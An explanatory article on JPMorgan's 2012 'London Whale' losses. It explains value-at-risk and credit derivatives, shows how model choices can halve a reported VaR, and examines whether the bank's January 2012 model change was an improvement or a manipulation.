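# The London Whale VaR revision: how a model change halved JPMorgan's reported risk, and why it was reversed

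## Value-at-risk, trading limits and JPMorgan's credit portfolio

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, then the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The contracts were in the Synthetic Credit Portfolio (SCP), which a small team in London ran for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), the unit that invested the bank's excess deposits. In January the CIO exceeded its limit on value-at-risk (VaR), a standard estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day. Later that month the bank adopted a new VaR model, and the CIO's reported risk fell by about half. By the end of March the portfolio was three times its size at the end of 2011. In May, as losses mounted, the bank went back to the old model. The press called the affair the "London Whale", after other traders' nickname for the man whose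 positions were big enough to move the market. The bank had authorised the position, which, according to *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018), separates this case from most other large trading losses.

### What VaR measures and what it leaves out

A VaR figure can be interpreted only with a time horizon and a confidence level. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% VaR of $95 million and the estimate is sound, it should lose more than $95 million on about 5 trading days in 100, or roughly 13 a year.

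Stated exactly, VaR is a quantile. Let L be the loss over the chosen horizon, with losses as positive numbers, and let q be the confidence level. The definition in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) then comes to this:

VaR_q = inf { x : P(L > x) ≤ 1 − q }

VaR is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing more than x is at most 1 − q. If q is 95%, that chance is at most 5%.

The definition of value-at-risk specifies a property the number must have, but not how to calculate it. Nobody can observe the distribution of tomorrow's losses, so modellers have to estimate it, and their estimates depend on their choices of data and technique. Two competent modellers can get quite different figures for the same positions on the same evening, and it may take many months of trading results to tell which was closer. Most of what happened at JPMorgan was possible only because the definition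 leaves the method of estimation open.

Even a perfect estimate of 95% VaR would show only where the bad days begin, not how bad they get. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper that proposes a replacement for VaR, counts this among the measure's faults. *Historical risk measures on stock market indices and energy markets* (2011) compares an asset with a 95% VaR of $1 million to another asset that could lose $1 billion. If an asset loses $1 million on 6 days in 100 and nothing on the other 94, its 95% VaR is $1 million. If one of those six losses were $1 billion instead, the VaR would still be $1 million, because the chance of losing more than $1 million would be only 1%.

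A one-day VaR also omits the cost of closing positions, because it treats them as fixed and values them at market prices. This does little harm for a modest holding in a busy market, which the owner could sell the same day at close to the quoted price. It does a lot of harm when one holder owns several weeks' worth of the market's normal trading, because selling takes more than a day and pushes the price against the holder. A portfolio can therefore lose many times its VaR over a few months without an implausible loss on any single day. The SCP's eventual loss was about 65 times the CIO's VaR limit, but that ratio doesn't by itself show that the model was wrong, since the limit applied to one day and the loss built up over many.

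### Historical simulation and JPMorgan's recipe

Methods for estimating VaR fall into two families. Parametric methods assume that losses follow a mathematical distribution, such as the normal bell curve, and fit it to the data. Historical simulation assumes no particular distribution. It applies the market moves of each past day to the positions the bank holds today and records what the portfolio would have gained or lost. The modeller sorts these hypothetical daily results and reads the VaR from the end with the largest losses. In a 2011 survey of 18 financial institutions by McKinsey and Solum Financial Partners, three quarters used historical simulation as their main approach. Another 15% used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible price moves from an assumed model.

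Monte Carlo simulation can overestimate or underestimate risk because real market data rarely fit a normal curve or any other standard curve, as *Estimation of tail risk measures in finance* (2024) cautions. Historical simulation doesn't require the data to fit a curve, but it assumes that the future will resemble the period in the data. Its main drawback, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, is that it can't adjust to the current state of the market. If a volatile week follows a calm year, for example, nearly all the data still come from the calm year.

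JPMorgan used historical simulation to calculate its 10-Q VaR, the one-day 95% figure that it compared with its limits and published in its quarterly Form 10-Q filings. An examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, described the method as averaging the 33 largest hypothetical losses from the last 264 trading days. If those 33 losses add up to $3.135 billion, the VaR is $95 million.

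JPMorgan's method averages the losses on the worst 12.5% of 264 days, whereas a 95% quantile is a single point, the loss on the 14th worst day, which only 13 days (just under 5%) exceed. The two methods give almost the same result if losses follow a normal distribution. The worst 12.5% of a normal distribution begins 1.15 standard deviations from the mean. The average of everything beyond a cut-off, measured in standard deviations, equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of outcomes beyond it. Here that is 0.206 divided by 0.125, or about 1.65. The 95% quantile of a normal distribution also lies about 1.65 standard deviations from the mean.

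Averaging the worst 33 days gives a steadier figure than using only the 14th-worst day. The average also responds to extreme losses, which the plain quantile does not. In the example of the asset that loses $1 million on 6 days in 100, turning one of the losses into $1 billion leaves the textbook VaR at $1 million but raises the average of the worst 12.5% from about half a million dollars to about $80 million. In effect, JPMorgan was computing an expected shortfall, the average loss over a set share of the worst cases, which *Expected Shortfall* recommends in place of VaR. The standard objection to VaR is therefore weaker against the bank's version.

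The average of the worst eighth of losses still reflects only the 264 days in the sample, so a disaster with no precedent in the past year contributes nothing. Its match with the 95% quantile also depends on losses following a bell curve. For a distribution with much fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for market data), the average is about 12% above the 95% quantile. This error overstates the risk, and it is small compared with the halving that the model change produced in January 2012.

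The calculation also reacts slowly to market turmoil. Suppose a turbulent day adds a hypothetical loss of $200 million to the list and pushes a $60 million loss out of the worst 33. The average rises by $140 million divided by 33, or a little over $4 million. A sharp jump in VaR usually happens because traders have changed their positions or somebody has changed how the model values them.

### Credit default swaps, indices and tranches

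The SCP held contracts based on the credit default swap, which works much like insurance on a debt. Suppose a fund buys five years of protection on $10 million of a company's bonds for 1% a year, or $100,000. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the fund the $6 million shortfall. The $10 million is the notional, the face amount that the two sides use to calculate payments but do not lend or borrow.

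The buyer of protection is short risk and gains when the company's credit worsens, while the seller is long risk and gains when it improves, even if there is no default. The yearly price of protection, called the spread, changes daily and is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the spread in the example widens from 100 to 150 basis points soon after the trade, the fund is paying $100,000 a year for protection that now costs $150,000. Over five years that advantage is worth a little under $250,000, allowing for the delay in receiving it and the chance that a default ends the payments early. The fund books a gain of that size at once, and the seller books the matching loss. The SCP's losses came far more from price changes like this one than from actual defaults.

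An index bundles many such swaps into one standard contract. The CDX investment-grade index, the main index of North American companies with good credit ratings, starts with 125 equally weighted companies. A seller of protection on $1 billion of the index insures $8 million of each company's debt. If one company defaults and its debt is then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays $4.8 million. New series of the index appear regularly, and the old ones keep trading. Series 9, the most important series in this story, covered 121 companies by 2012, and its ten-year contract ran until December 2017. Similar indices cover riskier "high-yield" companies and European companies.

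Tranches divide the losses on an index into layers. On that same $1 billion of index, the seller of protection on the layer from 0 to 3% bears the first $30 million of losses. At $4.8 million a default, the seventh default uses up that layer, and further losses fall on the seller of protection on the next one. A tranche's value depends on both how many defaults there are and whether they tend to cluster. This makes tranches harder to model than the index itself, and fewer people trade them.

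A book of such contracts can be long risk in one index and short risk in another, so its notional can be a poor guide to its risk. If high-yield spreads usually move four times as far as investment-grade spreads, a trader who buys protection on $1 billion of the high-yield index and sells it on $4 billion of the investment-grade index is roughly neutral, because when spreads widen, the gain on the first position covers the loss on the second. The positions stay balanced only as long as the four-to-one ratio holds. If investment-grade spreads widen while high-yield spreads don't move, the trader loses on the investment-grade position and gains nothing on the high-yield one. The SCP was a far more complex book of this kind, and its losses came from positions that partly offset one another.

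### The Chief Investment Office and its hedge

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank did not lend out, about $350 billion. Most of the money went into securities. The Synthetic Credit Portfolio (SCP) was much smaller, and it began with a sensible purpose. As a lender, JPMorgan is long credit risk, meaning that it loses money when borrowers default. A portfolio that was short credit risk would make money at those times and offset some of the losses. Bankers call this a macro hedge because it protects against a general downturn in credit and does not match particular loans.

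*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing*, which pieces the strategy together from public documents, reports that the bank had already used a similar portfolio successfully in the credit crisis of 2008–2009. In mid-2011 the CIO decided to build a short position again, possibly because credit conditions in Europe were deteriorating. By the end of the year senior management thought that conditions around the world were improving and that the bank needed less protection. A hedge would normally shrink at that point, but the SCP grew, which is the main reason to hesitate before calling it a hedge in 2012, even if it had been one before.

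Bruno Iksil, whom the press called the "Whale", was the portfolio's lead trader. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the CIO's credit trading in London. Martin-Artajo reported to Achilles Macris, the head of the CIO's international office. Macris reported to Ina Drew, who ran the whole CIO from New York and reported directly to Jamie Dimon, the bank's chairman and chief executive. Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst in the London office, developed the new VaR model.

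Risk managers were responsible for monitoring the traders. Keith Stephan handled market risk for the CIO in London, and Peter Weiland did so for the CIO as a whole. Irvin Goldman became the CIO's chief risk officer early in 2012, and John Hogan became chief risk officer for the entire bank that January.

### Why a lower risk figure saves capital

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, or capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. The amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are its assets multiplied by weights that the rules set according to risk. The weight may be 100% for a loan to an ordinary company and zero for a safe government's bond. If a bank aims to hold capital equal to 10% of its RWA, reducing RWA by $10 billion frees $1 billion, which it can lend, invest or return to shareholders.

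The capital rules for trading positions rely heavily on the bank's own models. Regulatory VaR is stricter than the VaR reported in the 10-Q: it uses a 99% confidence level and a ten-day horizon, and the rules multiply the result by at least three. If losses are normally distributed and independent from day to day, a one-day 95% VaR of $95 million corresponds roughly to a ten-day 99% VaR of $425 million. Three times that is nearly $1.3 billion of required capital. The rules convert required capital to RWA by multiplying it by 12.5 (the inverse of the basic 8% requirement), which gives about $16 billion. A model that halved the VaR would cut this part of RWA by about $8 billion. The real calculation for a book like the SCP had more components, and a bank may use different models for its limits and for its regulators, but a lower regulatory VaR reduces RWA in every version. A bank can reduce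 RWA by selling positions or by measuring them differently, and selling the SCP's positions was expensive.

### How a VaR limit works

A risk limit is a ceiling on a risk measure, and a breach occurs on any day the measure exceeds it. In early January 2012 the CIO's limit on its 10-Q VaR was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million.

The two limits could be close together, even though JPMorgan's investment bank ran a large trading business of its own, because different units seldom have their worst days at the same time. The VaR of the whole is therefore normally well below the sum of the units' VaRs. Textbook VaR doesn't guarantee this. *Expected Shortfall* notes that it is not sub-additive, which means that the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. When the measure is an average of the worst days, computed over the same 264 days for every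 unit, the combined figure cannot exceed the sum. Because the limits were so close, a rise in the CIO's VaR could push the entire bank over its limit, as it did that January.

Senior managers and risk staff set limits together, and at JPMorgan a change to the firmwide VaR limit needed the approval of Dimon and Hogan. Risk staff compare the latest VaR with the limit each day and report any breach. Notices of firmwide breaches went to the bank's operating committee, the small group of top executives around Dimon. VaR is therefore unusually visible, because a chief executive who never looks at individual credit trades will still hear that the bank has exceeded its VaR limit.

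After a breach, traders are supposed to cut their positions until VaR is back under the limit. If there is a good reason to wait, the people who approved the limit can raise it for a fixed period, so that someone senior has at least approved the extra risk. But the limit applies to a model's output, and a different model can bring that output below $95 million without any trades.

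## How a change of model lowers the VaR of an unchanged portfolio

A VaR model covers everything that goes into the figure except the positions: which past prices the modeller uses, how those prices are turned into possible moves for tomorrow, and how the bank combines the results. A change in any of these can lower the VaR even if the bank makes no trades. Daníelsson (2001) points out in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that every model has weaknesses and that its users worry about different errors. This is partly why competent modellers make different choices.

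The differences can be large. Daníelsson tested standard models on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, using about 2,500 daily forecasts for each series during the 1990s. He counted the days on which the loss exceeded the 99% VaR and divided by the number expected from a perfect model, so a ratio above 1 means that the model understated the risk. The ratio for one common model ranged from 0.37 to 2.18 across all the tests, and from 0.91 to 1.46 on the S&P 500 share index alone. Daníelsson considers single assets like these the easiest case for a model, and a book of offsetting positions is much harder.

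### A hedged book under two correlations

Suppose a book gains $2 million for every basis point that the spread on one index widens, and loses $2 million for every basis point that the spread on another widens. The daily change in each spread has a standard deviation of 4 basis points. The simplest way to calculate the VaR is the variance-covariance method, which assumes that the portfolio's value moves in proportion to the prices of its parts and that those prices follow a joint normal distribution (Mitra, 2009, *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance*). The modeller then needs only the standard deviations and the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two spreads move together.

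The variance of the book's daily result is

σ² = a²s₁² + b²s₂² + 2abρs₁s₂

where a and b are the gains per basis point on the two indices (2 and −2, in millions of dollars), s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the spreads (4 and 4), and ρ is the correlation. With these numbers,

σ² = 64 + 64 − 128ρ = 128(1 − ρ)

If the correlation is 0.6, the variance is 128 × 0.4 = 51.2. The standard deviation is the square root of that, $7.16 million, and multiplying by 1.645 gives a 95% VaR of $11.8 million. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance is 128 × 0.1 = 12.8, the standard deviation is $3.58 million and the VaR is $5.9 million.

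The hedged book's VaR is proportional to the square root of the gap between the correlation and 1. Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts that gap from 0.4 to 0.1, a quarter of its earlier size, so the VaR halves. The closer the correlation is to 1, the more a small revision to it changes the VaR. The table compares the hedged book with one that gains $2 million per basis point on both indices.

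| Correlation | 95% VaR, hedged book ($ million) | 95% VaR, both positions the same way ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 0.6 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 26.3 |

For the one-way book, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the VaR by 9%. Most warnings about correlation concern this kind of book. Brooks and Persand show in *Value-at-risk and market crashes* that VaR comes out too low if the model assumes constant correlations but they rise when markets become volatile. Daníelsson cites monthly figures for American and German shares, whose correlation was only 0.09 in months when both markets rose but 0.52 in months when both fell. (Under a normal distribution with average returns near zero, the two numbers would be about the same.) Someone who owns both therefore gets less benefit from diversification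 when markets fall. A higher correlation makes a hedge work better, so the danger for a hedged book is that the correlation falls.

Two honest modellers could easily arrive at correlations of 0.6 and 0.9 if they used different years or different price sources, but probably not if they used the same year of the same prices. With 250 daily observations and a stable relationship, an estimate will usually land within about 0.08 of a true correlation of 0.6, or within about 0.02 of a true correlation of 0.9.

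*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* applies the same method to the Synthetic Credit Portfolio as it stood on 23 March 2012. With correlations estimated from the previous 250 days, the portfolio's one-day 99% VaR was $339 million. It rose to $381 million under the worst correlations in a range covering 99% of plausible scenarios, and to $621 million under the worst correlations possible in the model. The positions and volatilities were the same in all three calculations. Replacing the normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one made less difference, raising the $339 million figure to $355 million.

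JPMorgan calculated its 10-Q VaR by historical simulation, which takes correlations from past prices rather than as a separate input. If the two indices moved together on most of the 264 days, the hypothetical losses on a hedged book are small. The choice of correlation is harder to notice because it is made by choosing the data.

### The other modelling choices

A shorter data window, or heavier weights on recent days, lowers VaR after markets calm down and raises it after they become turbulent. Suppose a spread's daily changes had a standard deviation of 8 basis points in the first half of the past year and 4 in the second half. A model that weights the whole year equally estimates a standard deviation of 6.3 basis points, while one that uses only the last six months estimates 4, so its VaR is 37% lower.

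Regulators have limited this freedom for capital purposes. According to Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, the rules required at least a year of data, with an average age of at least six months, after research had found that short windows could make VaR inaccurate. Daníelsson found that shorter windows were no more accurate and that longer ones gave steadier figures. His example from the Asian crisis of 1997 shows how erratic a fast-reacting model can be. Its VaR for Hong Kong's main share index reached 19% of the index's value, mainly because the index had just gained 18% in a day. The model treated a large gain as evidence of risk, just as it would a large loss. A bank that shortens its window after a calm spell therefore needs to justify the change, since greater accuracy is not an obvious reason for it.

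**Absolute or relative changes.** To apply a past price move to today's market, the modeller has to choose whether to measure it in absolute or relative terms. Suppose a spread widened from 200 to 210 basis points on some day last year and now stands at 100. The move was 10 basis points, or 5%, and 5% of today's spread is only 5 basis points. Relative changes therefore give a lower VaR than absolute changes when spreads are narrower than they were in the data window, and a higher one when they are wider.

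Using relative changes is defensible. Spreads on risky companies tend to move by more basis points than spreads on safe ones, and applying an absolute fall of 60 basis points to a spread that is now 50 makes no sense. *A factor-model approach* also uses relative changes. But if a bank switches to them after spreads have narrowed, its VaR falls immediately, and falls further each time spreads narrow again.

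Some credit derivatives trade too rarely to have a usable daily price. *A factor-model approach* identified 117 positions in the SCP but had enough data for only 93. Its calculation lost little, because those 93 made up $154 billion of a net notional of about $157 billion. A bank can also leave a position out, which lowers VaR if the position adds risk and raises it if the position was a hedge. More often, it uses the price history of a similar contract. In the two-index book, if the second index had no price history and the modeller used the first's, the correlation would be exactly 1 and the VaR would be zero.

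Stale prices cause the opposite problem. If a dealer doesn't update a quote for three days, the contract shows no change while its hedge moves, and then jumps on the fourth day. This makes the two look less correlated than they are, so the VaR of the hedged book is too high. Replacing stale quotes with current ones could legitimately lower it by a lot.

**Risk factors left out.** The correlations in *A factor-model approach* depend on five differences between contracts. For March 2012, the estimated correlation was about 0.69 between contracts that differed only in credit quality (investment-grade against high-yield), 0.70 between contracts that differed only in region, 0.81 between the shortest and longest maturities, 0.82 between an index and a tranche, and 0.95 between the series furthest apart. A model that leaves out one of these differences in effect treats contracts that differ only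 in that respect as perfectly correlated (a correlation of 1). If the two-index book paired investment-grade with high-yield, leaving out credit quality would cut its VaR from $10.4 million to zero.

The difference between series was the main driver of the worst case, which took the SCP's VaR to $621 million, even though these estimates make it look like the safest difference to ignore. A year of data can show which factors mattered that year, but a modeller who drops the rest assumes they will stay unimportant. JPMorgan's traders made a similar simplification when they balanced the portfolio using a measure of what it would gain or lose if every spread widened by 10% at once, which in effect sets every correlation to 1.

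**Netting.** Each side of the two-index book has a VaR of 1.645 × $8 million, or $13.2 million, on its own. A bank that adds the two reports $26.3 million. If it starts calculating them together, with a correlation of 0.6, it reports $11.8 million, a fall of 55% with no change in the data or the correlation. It can also lower one unit's VaR by moving positions between units. If two units hold one position each, transferring the second unit's position to the first lowers the VaR of both units without changing the bank's total risk.

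These choices compound. Three changes that each reduce VaR by 20% together reduce it by almost half, so VaR can fall very far even if no single change looks outrageous.

### Three ways to lower a reported VaR

A bank can report less risk on the same positions by changing its model. Mistakes in building the model can have the same effect, as the spreadsheet error in JPMorgan's new model did. Someone can also corrupt the inputs with false data, such as a wrong price or a hedge that doesn't exist. Checking only the model's mathematics won't reveal this, because the model itself may be sound. In the currency-trading fraud at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, risk managers relied too heavily on corrupted controls, according to *The Role of Spreadsheets in the Allied Irish Bank/Allfirst Currency Trading Fraud* (2009).

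A trader can also lower VaR without changing the model or the data, by choosing positions whose losses the model doesn't capture. These trades change the portfolio, but its real risk may rise while its VaR falls.

In Daníelsson's example, a bank whose VaR is too high buys options that cover losses above a level just below the VaR it wants to report. It also sells options that it must pay out on only when losses exceed its current VaR. He gives no dollar amounts, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a portfolio loses $100 million on 3 days in 100, loses $200 million on 1 day in 100, and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is $100 million. The bank buys an option that covers all losses above $50 million. At a fair price this costs $3 million, the average payout (3% of $50 million plus 1% of $150 million). To pay for it, the bank sells three options that each pay the buyer the amount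 by which the portfolio's loss exceeds $100 million. Each is worth 1% of $100 million, or $1 million.

On the 3 moderately bad days the bank now loses $50 million instead of $100 million. On the worst day it loses $50 million on the original portfolio after the protection pays out, plus $300 million on the options it sold. Its 99% VaR has fallen from $100 million to $50 million, and its worst loss has risen from $200 million to $350 million.

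Daníelsson argues that expected shortfall would make this trick impossible. In this example, JPMorgan's version of expected shortfall, the average of the worst 12.5% of days, would have stayed at $40 million, but only if the sample included the worst day. A bank can sell options that pay out only after a fall bigger than any in the last 264 days.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) starts from Armstrong and Brigo's earlier finding that a limit on VaR, or even on expected shortfall, does not restrain a trader who cares little about extreme losses if it applies only to the final outcome. It then shows that a limit enforced throughout the trading period can restrain such a trader if it is strict enough relative to the reward for taking risk. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with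 Risk Limits* also finds that VaR limits reduce risk-taking if the bank keeps re-evaluating them. JPMorgan checked its limits daily, so its arrangement was closer to the case in which limits can work. Neither result helps much, though, if the bank can change how it calculates VaR when the limit starts to bind.

A trader can also exploit errors in a VaR model without using options. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, consider a trader who knows where the model's estimates are wrong. Because the estimates come from past data, some will be too high and others too low, and the trader can choose positions whose true VaR exceeds the measured one. Suppose that 20 indices all have a true daily standard deviation of 4 basis points. An estimate from 264 days will typically be off by about 4% in either direction, and the lowest of the 20 estimates will on average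 be about 8% too low. A trader who knows that all 20 indices are equally risky can hold the one with the lowest estimate and take about 9% more risk under the same limit.

Ju and Pearson found that the same bias can arise without any such knowledge. A trader who uses the estimated volatilities and correlations to build a portfolio will tend to favour positions that look safer than they are. VaR was too low on average under all three assumptions they tested about the trader's goal, and in some circumstances the bias was very large.

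*Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* measured a related effect on market data. The portfolio that looked least risky in one period had 1.36 times its predicted risk in the next. In simulations of the same size, the ratio was 1.19. Since estimation error alone can produce the smaller gap, the rest probably came from changes in the market. *Second Order Risk* (2009) explains why the errors don't cancel out: optimisation steers the portfolio towards them, and the understatement grows with the number of assets relative to the number of days of data. The SCP had more than 100 positions and JPMorgan used 264 days of data, a ratio that would be alarming if the positions moved independently, but less so if a few common factors drove most of them. Still, a trader who keeps adding whichever hedge has tracked best over the past year will unintentionally end up with an understated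 VaR.

### How to tell an improvement from a manipulation

A lower VaR does not prove anything about motives, because improving a model also changes the figure. If losses follow a normal distribution, correcting the model that scored 0.37 in Daníelsson's tests would lower its 99% VaR by about 13%, and correcting the one that scored 2.18 would raise it by about 15%. Some legitimate corrections only raise VaR. *See the error of your VARs* describes one that adjusts for the error in estimating volatility from a sample. Without it, a 95% VaR behaves more like a 93% one, so the adjustment would add about 11% to the VaR.

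A halving is a much bigger change than any of these, but its size doesn't show whether the lower VaR is right either. Stale prices could give a hedged book a measured correlation of 0.6 when the true one is 0.9, and in that case the lower VaR would be right.

The best evidence on accuracy is a comparison of both models with actual results, and a halving is easy to test. If losses follow a normal distribution and the old 95% VaR was twice what it should have been, losses should exceed it about once in eight years. If the old figure was right and the new one is half of it, losses should exceed the new one on about one day in five. Before adopting the new model, the bank can calculate both figures for each day of the past year and count the days when losses exceeded each one. It has to use days that weren't used to build the new model, since almost anyone can fit a model to a year they have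 already seen.

A new model's accuracy doesn't show why a bank adopted it, since a bank may choose a good model only because it gives a lower figure, or a bad one in good faith. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a bank can easily understate VaR on purpose without breaking any rules, so compliance doesn't show good faith either. A better test of motive is whether the bank would have adopted the same model if it had raised the VaR. Evidence might include when the work began, whether the modellers discarded versions that gave higher figures, and whether the bank made the same change for portfolios where it raised the VaR.

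Senior managers who set a VaR limit of $95 million have in mind the amount of risk that $95 million represents under the current model. If a new model halves the VaR of the same positions and the limit stays the same, traders can hold twice as much. In the two-index book, raising the model's correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 would let a trader with a limit of $11.8 million double both positions. A bank that only wanted a better measurement would cut the limit to $5.9 million, or have someone senior decide openly that it should take more risk.

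## Why the model was changed: the January 2012 limit breach and the capital target

In January 2012 the CIO had two reasons to want a lower risk figure. The bank's senior managers had told it in late 2011 to cut its risk-weighted assets, and in mid-January it went over its VaR limit. A new VaR model seemed likely to help with both, which is partly why people still disagree about what the model was for.

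### The order to cut risk-weighted assets

The order came out of the annual budget, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's July presentation on its own inquiry into the losses. Closing positions would have been the simplest way to comply, but the CIO chose to offset them. It planned to shrink its short position by adding long positions in investment-grade indices, while keeping the protection that would pay out if individual companies defaulted.

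Whether offsetting lowers measured risk depends on the correlation the model uses. In the two-index book from the previous section, the half that gains $2 million for every basis point of widening has a 95% VaR of $13.2 million on its own. Adding the opposite position in the second index cuts the VaR to $5.9 million if the correlation is 0.9, but only to $11.8 million if it is 0.6. Below 0.5, adding the position raises the VaR, which reaches $14.4 million at a correlation of 0.4. A unit that plans to reduce risk by balancing its positions rather than selling them has a strong interest in a model that lowers VaR when positions offset each other.

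The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made public most of the internal emails and slides from these weeks, and published its findings in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). On 22 December 2011 Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, set out in an email how the CIO could cut RWA by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of this to come from model changes. For a bank that holds capital equal to 10% of RWA, those changes would free $700 million.

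Expecting a model change to save capital isn't improper in itself. New rules known as Basel 2.5 were going to raise the capital that banks held against trading books, and banks had to prepare new models for them. The CIO had also finished building its new VaR model by November, so Martin-Artajo may have been passing on a test result when he estimated the saving. Still, more than half of his plan was to measure the same positions differently, and he was counting on that saving before the bank's independent reviewers had finished reviewing the VaR model.

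Only $0.5 billion of the $7 billion was to come from VaR. By the capital arithmetic in the first section, RWA of $0.5 billion corresponds to $40 million of required capital. Dividing by the multiplier of three gives about $13 million of ten-day 99% VaR, or about $3 million of one-day 95% VaR. A month later, the CIO's VaR was forecast to fall by about $45 million, fifteen times as much. The conversion is crude, and the regulatory figure may have covered different positions or come from a different model, but these differences probably don't explain so large a gap. Either the CIO didn't foresee anything close to a halving of VaR when the plan was made in December, or it didn't expect most of the fall to count towards capital.

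A saving of $0.5 billion in RWA frees about $50 million of capital, which is a poor reason for a bank of JPMorgan's size to hurry a VaR model into use. The other models in the plan accounted for 13 times as much in RWA savings. This weakens the case that JPMorgan changed the model simply to save capital.

A presentation of 18 January 2012 put RWA at $40.3 billion on the bank's model and $20.9 billion on the CIO's own. The $19.4 billion gap was larger than the whole reduction in the December plan, so the CIO stood to gain more by persuading the bank to accept its model than by carrying out everything Martin-Artajo had listed. By then the CIO also had a more immediate problem, the breach of the VaR limit.

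### The breach of the VaR limits

The CIO's VaR was already high at the start of 2012. According to JPMorgan Chase's annual report, it averaged $57 million in 2011, peaked at $80 million and ended the year at $77 million. By 9 January it had reached $88 million, 93% of the CIO's $95 million limit. From 16 January the CIO was over that limit, and the bank as a whole was over its own limit of $125 million.

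The two limits were breached together because the CIO had become such a large part of the bank's total VaR. At the end of 2011, VaR was $76 million for the investment bank and its credit portfolio, $16 million for the mortgage business, and $113 million for the whole bank after diversification. Those figures imply that the investment bank's results were almost uncorrelated with those of the mortgage business and the CIO. The variance formula from the previous section then roughly shows how the bank's VaR changed as the CIO's rose, assuming nothing else changed.

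| CIO's VaR ($ million) | Implied VaR of the whole bank ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 77 (31 December) | 113 |
| 88 (9 January) | 121 |
| 95 (the CIO's limit) | 127 |
| 102 (the level from which staff forecast a 44% cut) | 132 |
| 57 (the forecast under the new model) | 99 |

On these estimates, the bank's VaR would pass $125 million just before the CIO's passed $95 million, even if every other unit's VaR stayed the same. The last row shows that a new model for the CIO could bring the whole bank back under its limit without anyone selling anything.

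Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, attributes the breach to the very large positions that Iksil had built up in the SCP. Turbulent markets are an unlikely explanation, since the bank's method reacted slowly to them and the CIO's VaR rose by about $25 million in under three weeks. The limit was therefore working, because the breach showed that the portfolio was growing quickly despite orders to use less capital.

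Notices of the VaR breach went to Dimon four days in a row. The CIO also exceeded limits related to the widening of credit spreads that quarter, but it dealt with those breaches itself, as JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in July. The bank had no limit specific to the SCP, whose risk was mixed in with that of the CIO's huge holdings of securities. The investment bank's credit derivatives desk, by contrast, had much more detailed limits.

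According to JPMorgan Chase's annual report, the bank's policy allowed a unit in breach to consult senior management instead of cutting its positions. In emails about how to end this breach, staff named the upcoming VaR model as the most important remedy. They forecast that it would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million, which implies that VaR was then about $102 million.

On 23 January, with the approval of Dimon and Hogan, the bank raised the firmwide limit from $125 million to $140 million until 31 January. The CIO received its own temporary limit of $105 million, which was more than the staff's forecast seemed to require, but by 27 January it had exceeded that too. According to Metrick, the CIO switched to the new model on 30 January, the day before the higher firmwide limit was due to expire.

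A temporary limit increase makes sense when the risk will fall before the increase expires, such as when a large trade is about to mature or when selling in a disorderly market would cost more than waiting. Here the managers were waiting for a different measurement of the risk, and they were relying on the reviewers to approve the new model by the end of the month.

The sequence shows how little the limit constrained the CIO. To bring its VaR down from $102 million to the $95 million limit, the CIO would have had to sell about 7% of the book, if every position contributed equally. With the forecast VaR of $57 million, it could instead have made the same positions two-thirds larger and stayed within the limit.

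### Manipulation or a better model

The Senate investigators found that the CIO had manipulated its models to show less risk. Risk.net, a trade publication, covered their findings under the headline *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, and described the capital measures as central to an effort to give the traders more freedom and reduce the capital they used. (The CRM, or Comprehensive Risk Measure, estimates what a credit portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress.)

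According to JPMorgan's own task force, the CIO developed the new model between August and November 2011 to prepare for Basel 2.5, and the bank's Model Review Group examined it from November to January. The task force called the model's approval and implementation inadequate. It maintained that a correct version would still have produced a lower VaR than the old model, but reported that implementation mistakes had lowered VaR further. Hagan, who developed the new model, also said the old one was too conservative.

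The bank was judging its own conduct and had good reason to prefer a finding of carelessness to one of deceit. It released the task force's final report on 16 January 2013, two days after agreeing to enforcement orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and it still faced litigation and other investigations. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the report described the task force's views on Dimon as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had reached about himself. In a footnote to the *Form 8-K* (2013) announcing the report, JPMorgan Chase conceded that others, including regulators, might view the facts differently.

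A committee of the board carried out a second review, with its own lawyers and an expert adviser, and agreed with the substance of the task force's report. The directors were willing to find fault, since they cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, half of what he received for 2011. But the pay cut was for the losses, which the board called a "serious mistake", and is consistent with either account of the model.

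JPMorgan Chase said in its July 2012 presentation that senior management had approved the increase in the firmwide limit in response to the breaches and "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. The bank had therefore already published the connection between the breach and the model, and the Senate investigators had little need to prove it. This is the most valuable line in the presentation, because it seems sensible to give the bank's statements more weight where they hurt its case than where they help it.

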